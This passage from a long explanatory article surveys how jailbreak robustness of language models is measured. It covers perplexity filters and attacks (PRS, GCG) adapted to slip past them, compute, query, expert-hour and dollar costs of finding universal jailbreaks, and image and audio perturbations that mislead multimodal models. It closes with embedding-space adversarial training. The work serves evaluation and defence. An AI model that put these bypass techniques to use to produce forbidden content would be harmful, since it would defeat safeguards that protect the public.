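where C(a, b) is how often the pair occurs, C(a) is how often a occurs, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary (32,000 for the Llama 2 tokenizer they used). The added 1 gives pairs that never occur a small probability instead of zero. A window of eight tokens has seven pairs, and its perplexity is

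PPL = (1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈ | w₇))^(1/7).

If every pair had a probability of 1 in 500, the perplexity would be 500. The window moves through the prompt one token at a time, and its perplexity must stay below 38,276 at every position. Boreiko and colleagues chose that threshold because 99.9% of windows from ordinary text fall below it.

The table below shows scores calculated by hand for two windows, using invented probabilities and treating each word as one token. The first window is "the ferry is now running to the island" and the second is "island copper whose violin beneath syrup ferry oboe".

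| Ordinary pair | One chance in | Nonsense pair | One chance in |
|---|---|---|---|
| the ferry | 20,000 | island copper | 10,000,000 |
| ferry is | 50 | copper whose | 100,000 |
| is now | 100 | whose violin | 100,000 |
| now running | 1,000 | violin beneath | 10,000,000 |
| running to | 50 | beneath syrup | 10,000,000 |
| to the | 10 | syrup ferry | 10,000,000 |
| the island | 2,000 | ferry oboe | 10,000,000 |

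The first column of numbers multiplies to 10¹⁷, and its seventh root is about 268, so the ordinary window passes easily. The second multiplies to 10⁴⁵, which gives a perplexity of about 2.7 million, some 70 times the threshold. (One in ten million is roughly what the formula gives for a pair that never occurs, when its first word occurs ten million times.)

The threshold is loose enough that a window can pass with three of those one-in-ten-million pairs, if its other four pairs are on average as ordinary as those in the ferry sentence. Its perplexity would then be about 24,000. In a window exactly at the threshold, the typical pair is less likely than a token picked at random from the whole vocabulary.

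Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten models, using 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. The strongest attack, called PRS, puts the request in a prepared template and improves a suffix by random changes. Without a filter, it succeeded on 89% of requests, averaged over the ten models. With the filter, the same prompts succeeded on none. GCG fell from 28% to about 1%. (The paper prints 9% for GCG, but that is the sum of the ten models' figures rather than their mean.)

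The team then adapted each attack to keep only changes that passed the filter. The success rate of PRS recovered to 82% and that of GCG to 24%. Testing only the original prompts would therefore have made the filter look almost perfect against PRS, although it lowered the success rate by only 7 percentage points once the attack was adapted. The filter helped Llama 2 7B more than most models, reducing the success rate of PRS from 82% to 63%. In Chen and colleagues' white-box tests, robustness with a perplexity filter fell to 0% on all three models.

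The adapted prompts are not fluent in the ordinary sense. On Llama 2 7B, adaptation cut the median perplexity of PRS suffixes from about 12 million to 36,045, just inside the limit. One adapted suffix includes the phrase "Does the chat have you remains safe". Its words are common and its adjacent word pairs are plausible enough, so a bigram table cannot detect that the phrase as a whole makes no sense.

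The attacks designed to produce natural-looking text gained no advantage from the perplexity limit either. PAIR, which has a language model write its prompts, averaged a 13% success rate with or without it. The limit works well as a shared rule for comparing attacks, because it showed that PRS and GCG did not need gibberish to outperform the other attacks, but it is much less useful as a limit on what an attacker can achieve.

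A stricter threshold protects better but rejects more legitimate text. With a threshold that passed only 95% of ordinary windows, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B in a test with 50 requests. The 99.9% figure also depends on the kind of text. It held for a set of ordinary instructions averaging 30 tokens, but a 1,000-token prompt has 993 windows, and the filter rejects the prompt if any of them fails. If each window had an independent 0.1% chance of failing, the filter would reject 63% of such prompts. The true share would be lower because overlapping windows tend to fail together, but measuring how much lower would require testing longer prompts.

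The filter's rejection rate also varied by language. It rejected 0.3% of the HarmBench requests in English, but 29.0% of their German translations, 37.7% of the French and 68.7% of the Finnish. It rejected none in Chinese or Korean, perhaps because the tokenizer splits those scripts into small pieces that follow one another predictably. A fluency budget set on English text therefore restricts a Finnish user far more than an attacker writing in English.

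### How much computation the attack takes

In computer security, a system's work factor is the effort an attacker needs to break it. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply this idea to jailbreaks. They describe two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt and the other only on the tenth. With a limit of ten attempts, both have a 100% attack success rate, although the second takes ten times the effort.

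They measure effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. Running a language model over some text, called a forward pass, takes about

2 × parameters × tokens

operations, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A backward pass, which computes the gradients that GCG uses, costs about twice as much as a forward pass. Boreiko and colleagues use the same estimates.

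For example, if one step of GCG targets a model with 7 billion parameters, and the request and suffix together have 100 tokens, a forward pass takes 2 × 7 billion × 100, or 1.4 trillion, FLOPs. The other settings in this example follow Ehghaghi and colleagues, who test 128 candidate suffixes per step and use a judge model with 8 billion parameters.

| Part of the step | Trillion FLOPs |
|---|---|
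| One forward and one backward pass, to choose promising changes | 4.2 |
| 128 forward passes, to test candidate suffixes | 179.2 |
| The target writes a 250-token response | 3.5 |
| The judge reads 2,000 tokens | 32.0 |
| Total | 218.9 |

Ten steps take about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, or 22 seconds on a chip that sustains 100 trillion operations per second. An attack that only puts the request into a ready-made template skips the computation in the first two rows and uses 35.5 trillion FLOPs per step. On this count, GCG takes about six times as many FLOPs. If the attacker reads the responses instead of using a judge model, the ratio rises to 53. A FLOP budget therefore has to specify which models' computation it includes.

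Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the share of requests for which the jailbreak succeeds against the average computation spent, and summarise each curve by the computation needed to succeed on half of the requests. For GCG, this rose from 20 trillion FLOPs on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 400 trillion on the 7-billion version. Most of this twentyfold increase would have appeared even if both searches had taken the same number of steps, because the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters and each forward pass therefore takes about 15 times as much computation. They conclude that larger models are harder to attack with GCG, and the success rate after ten steps did fall, from 99% to 73%.

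The paper's absolute FLOP totals are also safer for rough comparisons than as estimates of the compute an attacker needs, because they cannot include the judge at its stated length. By the paper's own formula and token counts, the judge alone uses at least 29 trillion FLOPs each time it reads a response, but the paper reports that a template attack succeeded on half of the requests to the smallest model with an average of 8.2 trillion FLOPs.

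Researchers disagree about whether a defence deserves credit for making attacks require more computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that increasing the computation required could protect a model as effectively as lowering the attack's success rate. Boreiko and colleagues compared their bigram filter with one that uses Llama 2's own perplexity, and the adapted PRS attack had a 62% success rate against both. The median search took 5.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs against the bigram filter and 2.3 × 10¹⁷ against the Llama 2 filter. They say the extra computation gives a false sense of security, because researchers with fixed resources may fail to find attacks that exist.

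On the chip in the earlier example, the difference is 9 minutes versus 39 minutes. An extra 30 minutes would deter few people with a serious purpose, so Boreiko and colleagues have the stronger argument here. A defence that multiplied the required computation by a million would deter more of them, provided that no attack needing less computation got around it.

The formula counts only the computation used in the evaluator's own attack. Boreiko and colleagues point out that a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as a zero-FLOP attack, however much work went into finding its entries. PRS has a smaller version of this problem, since it starts from templates and suffixes that other people prepared.

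They reply that providers are likely to patch published jailbreaks in newer models, so a copied prompt soon stops being useful. Even if copies eventually fail, the measurement is still flawed. One remedy is to report the compute used to find a jailbreak separately from the compute used to run it again. If a search takes 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs and the result works on 1,000 requests, the search adds 2.2 trillion FLOPs per request, less than the target model uses to write its response.

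An attacker can also reduce computation by optimising on a smaller model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG suffixes on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and sent them to a different model with 8 billion parameters. After ten steps, the suffixes succeeded on 15% of requests. The success rate levelled off early, which suggests that further computation on the small model would not have helped much.

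### How many queries the attack takes

Outsiders don't know how many parameters most commercial models have, so they can't calculate the FLOPs. They can count queries. The attack success rate at a budget of B queries is

ASR@B = requests with at least one success in the first B queries / all requests.

Each request has its own budget of B. Plotting ASR@B for every B up to some maximum gives an ASR curve, which never falls as B increases.

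If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%, compared with the 98% calculated for Generation Exploitation's 392 responses. But a 1% success rate on single attempts does not imply 63% after 100, because some requests may be harder than others. The three invented models below all have a 1% success rate on the first query.

| Chance of success on each attempt | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 |
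|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 2% for half of the requests, zero for the rest | 1% | 9.1% | 43% |
| 100% for one request in 100, zero for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

An evaluator therefore has to run repeated attempts instead of extrapolating from one. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends reporting how the chance of at least one confirmed failure grows with the number of interactions. It also recommends sending the unmodified request as many times as the attack may query the model, since repetition alone may explain part of an attack's success.

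He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, compared 11 jailbreak methods with the same limit on queries to the target. On 200 HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B, two of the methods changed places:

| | ASR@5 | ASR@100 | Average queries used, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First method | 60.5% | 91.5% | 16.2 |
| Second method | 43.5% | 96.0% | 27.4 |

At 5 queries, the first method leads by 34 requests, which is too many to plausibly be due to chance. At 100 queries, the second method leads by nine. If the two sets of results were independent, that gap would be just within the usual 95% margin of error. It is therefore safer to conclude that the first method lost its lead than that the second was clearly better at 100. Testing only at 5 queries would have led to a different recommendation than testing only at 100.

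Average query counts and final success rates can also favor different methods. The first method used fewer queries on average even with a limit of 100, because its successes tended to come early. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes combining speed and success by discounting each success according to the number of extra queries it took. Under the paper's chosen setting, a success on the first query scores 1, while one that uses the whole budget can score as little as 0.8. An attack that breaks 80% of requests on the first query could therefore score the same as one that breaks all of them on the last. Someone who needs a single answer and has plenty of time would prefer the second attack, so the curve is more informative than the combined score.

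Judging errors also accumulate with the number of attempts. If an automated judge mistakes 1% of refusals for harmful answers, its errors are independent, and the evaluation stops at the first apparent success, a model that refuses everything will seem to fail on 63% of requests after 100 queries each. Boreiko and colleagues checked six judges against 2,000 human-labelled responses and found false-positive rates from 3% to 10%. Plain refusals are probably easier to judge than that mix of responses, but evaluations with large query budgets still need human checks on the successes they count.

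He and colleagues chose queries over FLOPs for two further reasons. Every attack made without access to the model's parameters has to query the target. Providers also limit how fast customers can send queries, and may warn or ban an account that keeps sending harmful ones, so target queries are scarcer than computation for many attackers.

A query limit doesn't restrict the work an attacker does without querying the target. Many methods use a second model to write or improve prompts before sending them. The method that needed the fewest target queries in the comparison, 3.9 on average across five models, used such a model heavily. He et al. therefore count calls to the second model separately. In the extreme case, an attacker does the whole search on a downloaded model and sends the target one finished prompt.

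### What laboratories and government testers report

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported something close to ASR@5. In its 2024 tests, repeating the same attack five times produced harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. Because every model scored near the maximum, these results don't show which one is better protected.

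UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* instead measures how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests to the same model. The institute has found one for every system it has tested, so the systems differ in how long it took. In tests of biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart, the earlier system took 10 minutes of expert time and the later one took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

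The 10-minute result used a vulnerability that was already public, which counts against the argument that published jailbreaks soon stop working, at least for that system. The second system required a new jailbreak. The comparison shows a large improvement, but the factor of 40 comes from one search on each system, and another expert might have been faster or slower.

The expert time needed for a jailbreak also varies with the type of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team (specialists who simulate attacks), reports 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The statement that a model "took five hours to jailbreak" is therefore incomplete without the type of request. Models whose parameters anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break.

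An hour of expert time can include a lot of automated work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team using its own algorithm to send a model thousands of prompts after an initial refusal. It also reports that the team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Two teams could each report six hours after using very different numbers of queries. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so human hours may become a poorer guide to total effort.

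The testers also have access that ordinary attackers lack. OpenAI has given the institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some defences so that the testers could examine others separately. Someone without this access would probably need longer. UK AISI likewise expects that a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. However, a novice could use an attack that an expert has published.

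Companies sometimes report their own search effort. In its account of GPT-5.6's safeguards, OpenAI says that it used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. If each GPU sustained 100 trillion operations per second, that is about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOPs, or more than 100 million times the ten-step GCG search above. The search was extensive, but to measure robustness, a reader would also need to know how many jailbreaks it found and how quickly.

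*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak. The team, at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, assembled 67 known jailbreak techniques and tested 1,000 random combinations on each model. They call a combination universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

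Their main formula assumes an attacker who watches the budget. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests, discards it if fewer than four succeed, and tests the survivors on 103. The expected cost is roughly

price per query × combinations tried × queries per combination,

with a correction for combinations that are nearly the same. The 103 comes from a statistical calculation. It is the number of requests needed to have an 80% chance of recognising a jailbreak that works 85% of the time, while accepting one that works only 75% of the time in no more than 5% of cases.

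A simpler method divides total spending by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which gives headline figures of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok in the cyber area, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives $24 by this method, while the more detailed formula gives $206. An attacker who skipped the first test and ran every combination on all 103 requests would spend $954. Timm and colleagues found that the choice of method changed the prices but not the order of the models.

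No combination was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, for which the leaderboard gives a cost of more than $14,200. Such a bound follows from failed trials. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, then with 95% confidence no more than about 3 in 1,000 of the possible combinations work, so an attacker should expect to try at least 333 before finding one. The bound applies only to an attacker who draws combinations at random from the same techniques. The leaderboard leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, including GCG.

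Expert selection made a large difference even without such attacks. When experts selected 500 combinations from the same techniques, 77% were universal on Grok, compared with 6.3% of randomly selected ones. On Gemini, the share rose from 1.8% to 46%. An estimate based on random search therefore overstates the resources needed by a skilled attacker who already has the toolkit. It also leaves out the resources that someone starting from nothing would need to build that toolkit.

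Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 with either random or expert-chosen combinations. But Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI's experts found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. The tests used different requests and gave the testers different access, and OpenAI may have changed its safeguards between them. Still, a model with a high price on the leaderboard may fail against a determined expert.

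### Comparing the measures

| Measure | What it leaves free | Who can observe it | Real attacker it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram perplexity | Meaning, length, computation and number of attempts | Anyone with the prompt and the table of counts | Someone whose target uses a similar filter |
| FLOPs | Wording, human effort and copied prompts | The attacker, or an evaluator who knows the size of every model involved | Someone who runs a search on their own computers |
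| Queries to the target | Wording and all work done elsewhere | The attacker and the provider | Someone with a limited or monitored account |
| Expert hours | Wording, computation and queries | The people doing the test | A skilled person developing a new attack |
| Dollars to a universal jailbreak | Techniques outside the toolkit and the cost of building it | Anyone with the toolkit and paid access to the model | Someone who buys queries and tries known techniques |

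Of these measures, a provider can enforce limits only on perplexity and number of queries. It can reject prompts above a perplexity threshold, and it can slow or close an account that sends too many suspicious queries. FLOPs, expert hours and dollars are estimates of what an attacker will need, and a richer or more patient attacker can exceed them. An attacker may also get around a query limit by opening several accounts or sharing the work with others.

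FLOPs and queries together are the best measure for comparing two automated attacks on the same open model, since another team can reproduce both counts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that attacks given the same number of responses from the target can use different amounts of computation, and its ranking of attacks reversed when the budgets changed. For a commercial system, expert hours come closer to a serious attacker's effort, but they are the hardest measure to reproduce. The leaderboard's prices are easier to reproduce but come from a narrower set of attacks.

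The three measures of effort all apply to the person who finds a jailbreak. Suppose an expert uses seven hours and 10¹⁷ FLOPs to find one, then posts it online. The next person needs a few minutes, one query and no computation. For that person, the relevant measure is how long the jailbreak keeps working. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, adds mitigations and tests again, which can shorten that time for a model on its own servers. UK AISI points out that nobody can do the same for a model whose parameters people have already downloaded.

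## Using norm bounds on image, audio and embedding inputs to language models

Many language models now accept images and audio, which, unlike text, an attacker can change by tiny amounts. Researchers studying these multimodal models therefore reuse the norm balls from image and speech research. Some researchers also apply norm balls to embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model turns tokens into before processing them, and train models to withstand small changes to those numbers.

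### Pixel limits for models that describe pictures

A caption can be right or wrong for a given picture, so a pixel limit can serve the same purpose in a captioning test as in a test of an image classifier. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) paired each source photograph with an unrelated target photograph, then altered the source to try to make commercial models give it a caption that fitted the target.

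The team had no access to the commercial models' internals, so they optimised the changes on three public versions of CLIP, a network that turns images into vectors. Each of the 300 steps moves the altered photograph's vectors closer to the target's, then limits each colour value's total change to ε. The commercial model captions both the altered photograph and the target. GPT-4o then scores the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success.

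Every attack in the comparison had an L-infinity limit of 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 limit and four times the one RobustBench uses for ImageNet photographs. The team also tried other limits on 100 pairs of photographs and averaged the results over GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The L2 distances in this table follow from the image size of 224 × 224 pixels.

| L-infinity limit | Share of the colour range | Largest L2 distance | Average success rate |
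|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.6% | 6.1 | 4.0% |
| 8/255 | 3.1% | 12.2 | 28.3% |
| 16/255 (default) | 6.3% | 24.3 | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | 12.5% | 48.7 | 80.0% |

The attack almost never works at the RobustBench limit for photographs, so the main result depends heavily on the larger default. Yuan and colleagues say 32/255 is far above the conventional range for imperceptible changes, but they describe their goal at 16/255 as an image "visually indistinguishable" from the source. That is doubtful, since viewers in Redgrave and Czajka's study noticed most changes of only 8/255 in photographs of the same size. A different attack may be harder to see, but only a test with viewers could justify the claim.

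The pixel limit is also a poor measure of an attack's strength unless the search is known. At 16/255, Yuan and colleagues had a success rate of only 29.0% with 50 steps, about the same as with 300 steps at 8/255. Four older attacks never succeeded on any of the three models at 16/255. When the team replaced the three CLIP networks with one, the success rates were 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude and 14% on Gemini.

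Loosening the definition of success would raise the success rate more than doubling the pixel limit to 32/255 did. In the main test with 1,000 pairs, the success rate averaged 57.4% over the three models. Counting any caption similarity above 0.3 as a success would raise it to 84.7%.

### Waveform limits for models that hear

In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) attacked models that answer questions about videos with sound. They had full access to their main target model and changed only the audio. Their perturbation is a single ten-second sound that they add to every clip, repeating it when the clip is longer. No sample of this sound may exceed ε, which they set to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0.

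These limits are on a scale where full volume is 1, and even the smallest is very loose. It equals about 9,830 steps on the 16-bit scale, roughly 25 times the largest limit Neekhara and colleagues tested on speech recognisers. A limit of 1.0 allows the added sound to be as loud as an audio file can hold.

The limit doesn't fix the distance between the original recording and the attacked one either, because after adding the sound, the team divide the whole waveform by its peak so that it fits between −1 and 1. If the speech peaks at 0.2 and the added sound at 1.0, and the two peaks coincide, the total is 1.2. Dividing by 1.2 shrinks the speech peak to 0.17 and the added peak to 0.83, so the attack makes the original speech quieter as well as adding noise to it.

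The scale-invariant signal-to-noise ratio (SI-SNR) is a better guide to the result. It compares, in decibels, the energy of two parts of the attacked audio: a rescaled copy of the original and the remainder. At 0 dB the two energies are equal. The table shows five of the team's seven attack objectives. Success is the share of correct answers that became wrong on AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos.

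| What the attack tries to do | SI-SNR | Noise energy relative to the original | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six individual objectives at once | −6.23 dB | 4.2 times | 96.0% |
| Change the output of the audio encoder | −1.77 dB | 1.5 times | 89.1% |
| Draw the model's attention to the sound | 0.33 dB | 0.93 times | 56.2% |
| Change the model's hidden layers | 0.56 dB | 0.88 times | 15.1% |
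| Make the correct answer less likely | −11.48 dB | 14 times | 10.3% |

The team describe attacks with an SI-SNR above 0 dB as having low perceptual distortion. But at 0 dB the noise is as strong as the recording, and most of the limits in speech-recognition studies were between 20 and 45 dB. Their other evidence is a low score on LPIPS, an image-similarity measure that they applied to spectrograms (pictures of sound), and they used no human ratings. They started the search from a recording of bells, which they found made the added sound more natural when played alone. A listener might therefore hear the sound without suspecting an attack, but this doesn't show that the sound would go unnoticed.

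Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues also report that a larger limit did not always produce a stronger attack. For the objective aimed at the audio encoder, success was 49.2% at 0.3, 51.9% at 0.7 and 73.5% at 1.0, and they call the result at 0.7 unexpectedly weak. A larger norm ball contains every perturbation in a smaller one, so the best possible attack cannot get worse as the limit rises, and a fall in measured success means the search failed to find the best perturbation.

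### Files from other people and files from the user

A perceptual limit makes sense when an attacker supplies a file that other people will also see or hear. A seller might alter a product photograph so that a shopping assistant misdescribes it, while shoppers see nothing odd. Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues suggest that an attacker could add sound through a compromised microphone, a loudspeaker in the room or a transmission channel, although they added it digitally in all their experiments. People in the room would hear the loudspeaker, but if the microphone sends its signal only to the model, nobody would hear the altered version and a limit on audibility would have no purpose.

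A user who uploads their own picture to get forbidden content does not need to hide the manipulation from anyone. They can change every pixel, write the request across the image or upload pure noise. As with typed jailbreaks, the model has failed if it produces the forbidden content, whatever the input was.

Schwinn and colleagues give two reasons for constraining a perturbation: to reflect practical limits, including the need to stay undetected, and to make the test meaningful, since an attacker without constraints can usually defeat any defence. When users upload their own images, a pixel limit can serve only the second purpose. It allows a fair comparison between two attacks, but a defence that holds within 16/255 has been tested on only a small part of what the user could send.

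The user does need the model to understand the request. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Jailbreak*, built a benchmark around that requirement and set no norm ball. They turned 1,495 written jailbreak prompts into speech, then searched for combinations of edits that made models refuse less often. The edits included changes in pitch and speed, short cuts, fades, and added rain or music. The rule for an edited recording x′ is

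S(x, x′) ≥ 0.638,

where S is the similarity between the transcripts of the original and edited recordings. This allows a change of speed that would be enormous in any sample-by-sample norm, provided that the words survive.

The threshold comes from a listening test in which three students rated the intelligibility of 150 clips from 0 to 10, with ten clips from each of 15 rounds of accumulating edits. After 13 rounds, most clips scored below 4, the level at which some of the speech may be incomprehensible. The team then applied 13 rounds to the whole benchmark, transcribed the results with Whisper, and used the average similarity to the original transcripts as the threshold.

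The rule is lenient because the average comes from recordings so distorted that listeners found them hard to understand. If the average is near the median, about half of those recordings would pass. Song and colleagues partly compensate by stopping at 10 rounds and checking by hand that the final clips are intelligible.

Their results suggest that some meaning was still lost. Attack success rose on all five models they compared, for example from 23.5% to 31.4% on GPT-4o and from 61.1% to 73.7% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. But they counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success. The responses also became less relevant to the request on all five models, and an automated judge found fewer policy violations. (The policy figures may not be strictly comparable, because those for the unedited recordings match the full benchmark while the other scores do not.) If a model misinterprets a harmful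 spoken request, it may answer a different question instead of refusing, and they would count that as a jailbreak.

### Training against changes to embeddings

Searching for real suffixes makes adversarial training slow. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, searched the space of embeddings instead, where an attacker can follow the gradient directly. For a harmful request x and a harmful reply ŷ, the attack solves

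maximise log p(ŷ | E(x) + δ), subject to ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every token i.

Here E(x) is the request's list of embeddings, δᵢ is the change to the embedding of token i, and p is the probability that the model gives to the reply. Researchers call this step the inner maximisation, because it runs inside the training loop:

1. Start with a harmful request, a harmful reply and a refusal.
2. Compute how each number in the embeddings affects the probability of the harmful reply, and move the numbers in the direction that raises it.
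3. Keep every token's change within ε, and repeat until there have been ten steps.
4. Adjust the model's parameters so that, with the altered embeddings, the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful reply less likely.

One version of the method also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. The other penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

Each embedding attack takes 10 forward and 10 backward passes through the model. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes, needs 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes, about 128 times as many in total. On one A100 chip, a training update took 3.2 seconds with the embedding attack and 1,568 seconds with R2D2.

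Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, changed the activations that the model passes from layer to layer, at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. Their attack makes a harmful reply more likely and a harmless one less likely. It changes activations only at the positions of the prompt, not those of the reply, and each layer has its own L2 limit on the change.

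### How researchers choose the radius

The typical length of an embedding vector varies between models, so Xhonneux and colleagues set ε as a fraction of each model's average embedding length. They used 0.1 for Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, 0.075 for Zephyr, and 0.05 for Mistral and Llama 2. If the average length is 2, an ε of 0.1 lets each token's vector move by up to 0.2.

They did not derive these fractions from anything a user might type. In a separate experiment, they trained seven Gemma models with radii between 0.00125 and 0.3, while also varying another training setting. Larger radii tended to make models more robust and less useful. At the extremes, one model was highly robust but had no measurable usefulness, and another was less robust than the original. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise chose their limits by trying several values, much as one would tune a learning rate.

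The test used to measure a model's usefulness can affect which radius looks best. The Gemma experiment used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that such tests usually leave out the chat template, the standard formatting around a user's message. A model can refuse most requests in a real chat and still do well on MMLU, so choosing a radius by MMLU alone could produce a model that refuses too often.

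### Why the radius matches no set of prompts

A norm ball of radius 0.1 average embedding lengths around a request probably contains no other text. By the same conversion as for synonym vectors, two embedding vectors of average length are that close only if their cosine similarity is at least 0.995. Morris and colleagues required only 0.9 for acceptable synonyms, though in a different set of word vectors. Two unrelated tokens whose vectors are at right angles are 1.41 average lengths apart, about 14 times the radius.

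The norm ball also excludes suffixes. Perturbations within it change the vectors of the tokens already in the request but not the number of tokens, and a 20-token suffix makes the prompt longer. A larger radius would eventually admit some word substitutions, but never a suffix. Almost every point in the ball is a sequence of vectors that no typed text can produce.

The same problem affects hidden layers. Swapping one token can change the activations at layer 16 a lot, and there may be many activations close to the original that no prompt can produce. Even a proof that no attack within these norm bounds works would not certify the model against paraphrases or suffixes.

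Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can carry out this attack by feeding the model altered embeddings directly, but they have no reason to keep the changes within ε. Rando and colleagues note that attackers with this access can also fine-tune the model or remove parts of it.

### How much protection it gave against real prompts

Embedding training therefore protects against real prompts only if it generalises to them, which has to be tested with real prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues attacked their models on 40 HarmBench requests with GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts. On Zephyr, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after embedding training, compared with 40% after R2D2. With one version of the training, Phi-3-Mini resisted all three attacks on every request, although with only 40 requests, each attack's true success rate could still be as high as about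 7%. With the other version, PAIR still often succeeded on Phi-3-Mini and Mistral.

The team also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggested that embedding attacks, which take less compute, could be used in place of GCG. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is what such a correlation would give with only four models, all of them versions of Gemma. That is too few to show that the relationship holds for other models or attacks.

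Sheshadri and colleagues give a fuller comparison for Llama-3-8B. Their refusal training teaches the model to prefer harmless replies, without using any attacks during training. In the last column, the training also includes attacks on both embeddings and hidden layers. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. In a many-shot attack, the attacker puts a long series of compliant examples before the request.

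| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With embedding and hidden-layer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt, an earlier token search | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training without perturbations accounts for most of the improvement against every attack except PAIR, which it made more successful. Adding the perturbations lowered all the remaining attack success rates, but also lowered the MMLU score by about 2.5 percentage points. Xhonneux and colleagues had found that fine-tuning Gemma without attacks did not make it more robust, so the benefit of the perturbations seems to depend on the model and on the rest of the training. The absolute success rates may be too high, because Sheshadri and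 colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the "successes" counted by their automated grader were false.

Other prompts could still jailbreak the models. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models and the R2D2 model refused a request that began "Tell me" but accepted the same request when it began "Could you please". The training requests had mostly been commands, so the models had partly learned to refuse a style of sentence. Sheshadri and colleagues jailbroke their Llama 3 model by hand, though with some difficulty.

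In 2026, Rando and colleagues listed latent-space training among the defences whose security nobody can formally quantify, and wrote that the original evaluations of some of these defences had overestimated their robustness. Researchers have stopped relying on embedding attacks alone. *MixAT* (2025) combines them with attacks made of real tokens, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this combination improves on embedding-only methods at a similar running time. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) looks for a theoretical reason why training on embedding attacks helps against typed prompts.
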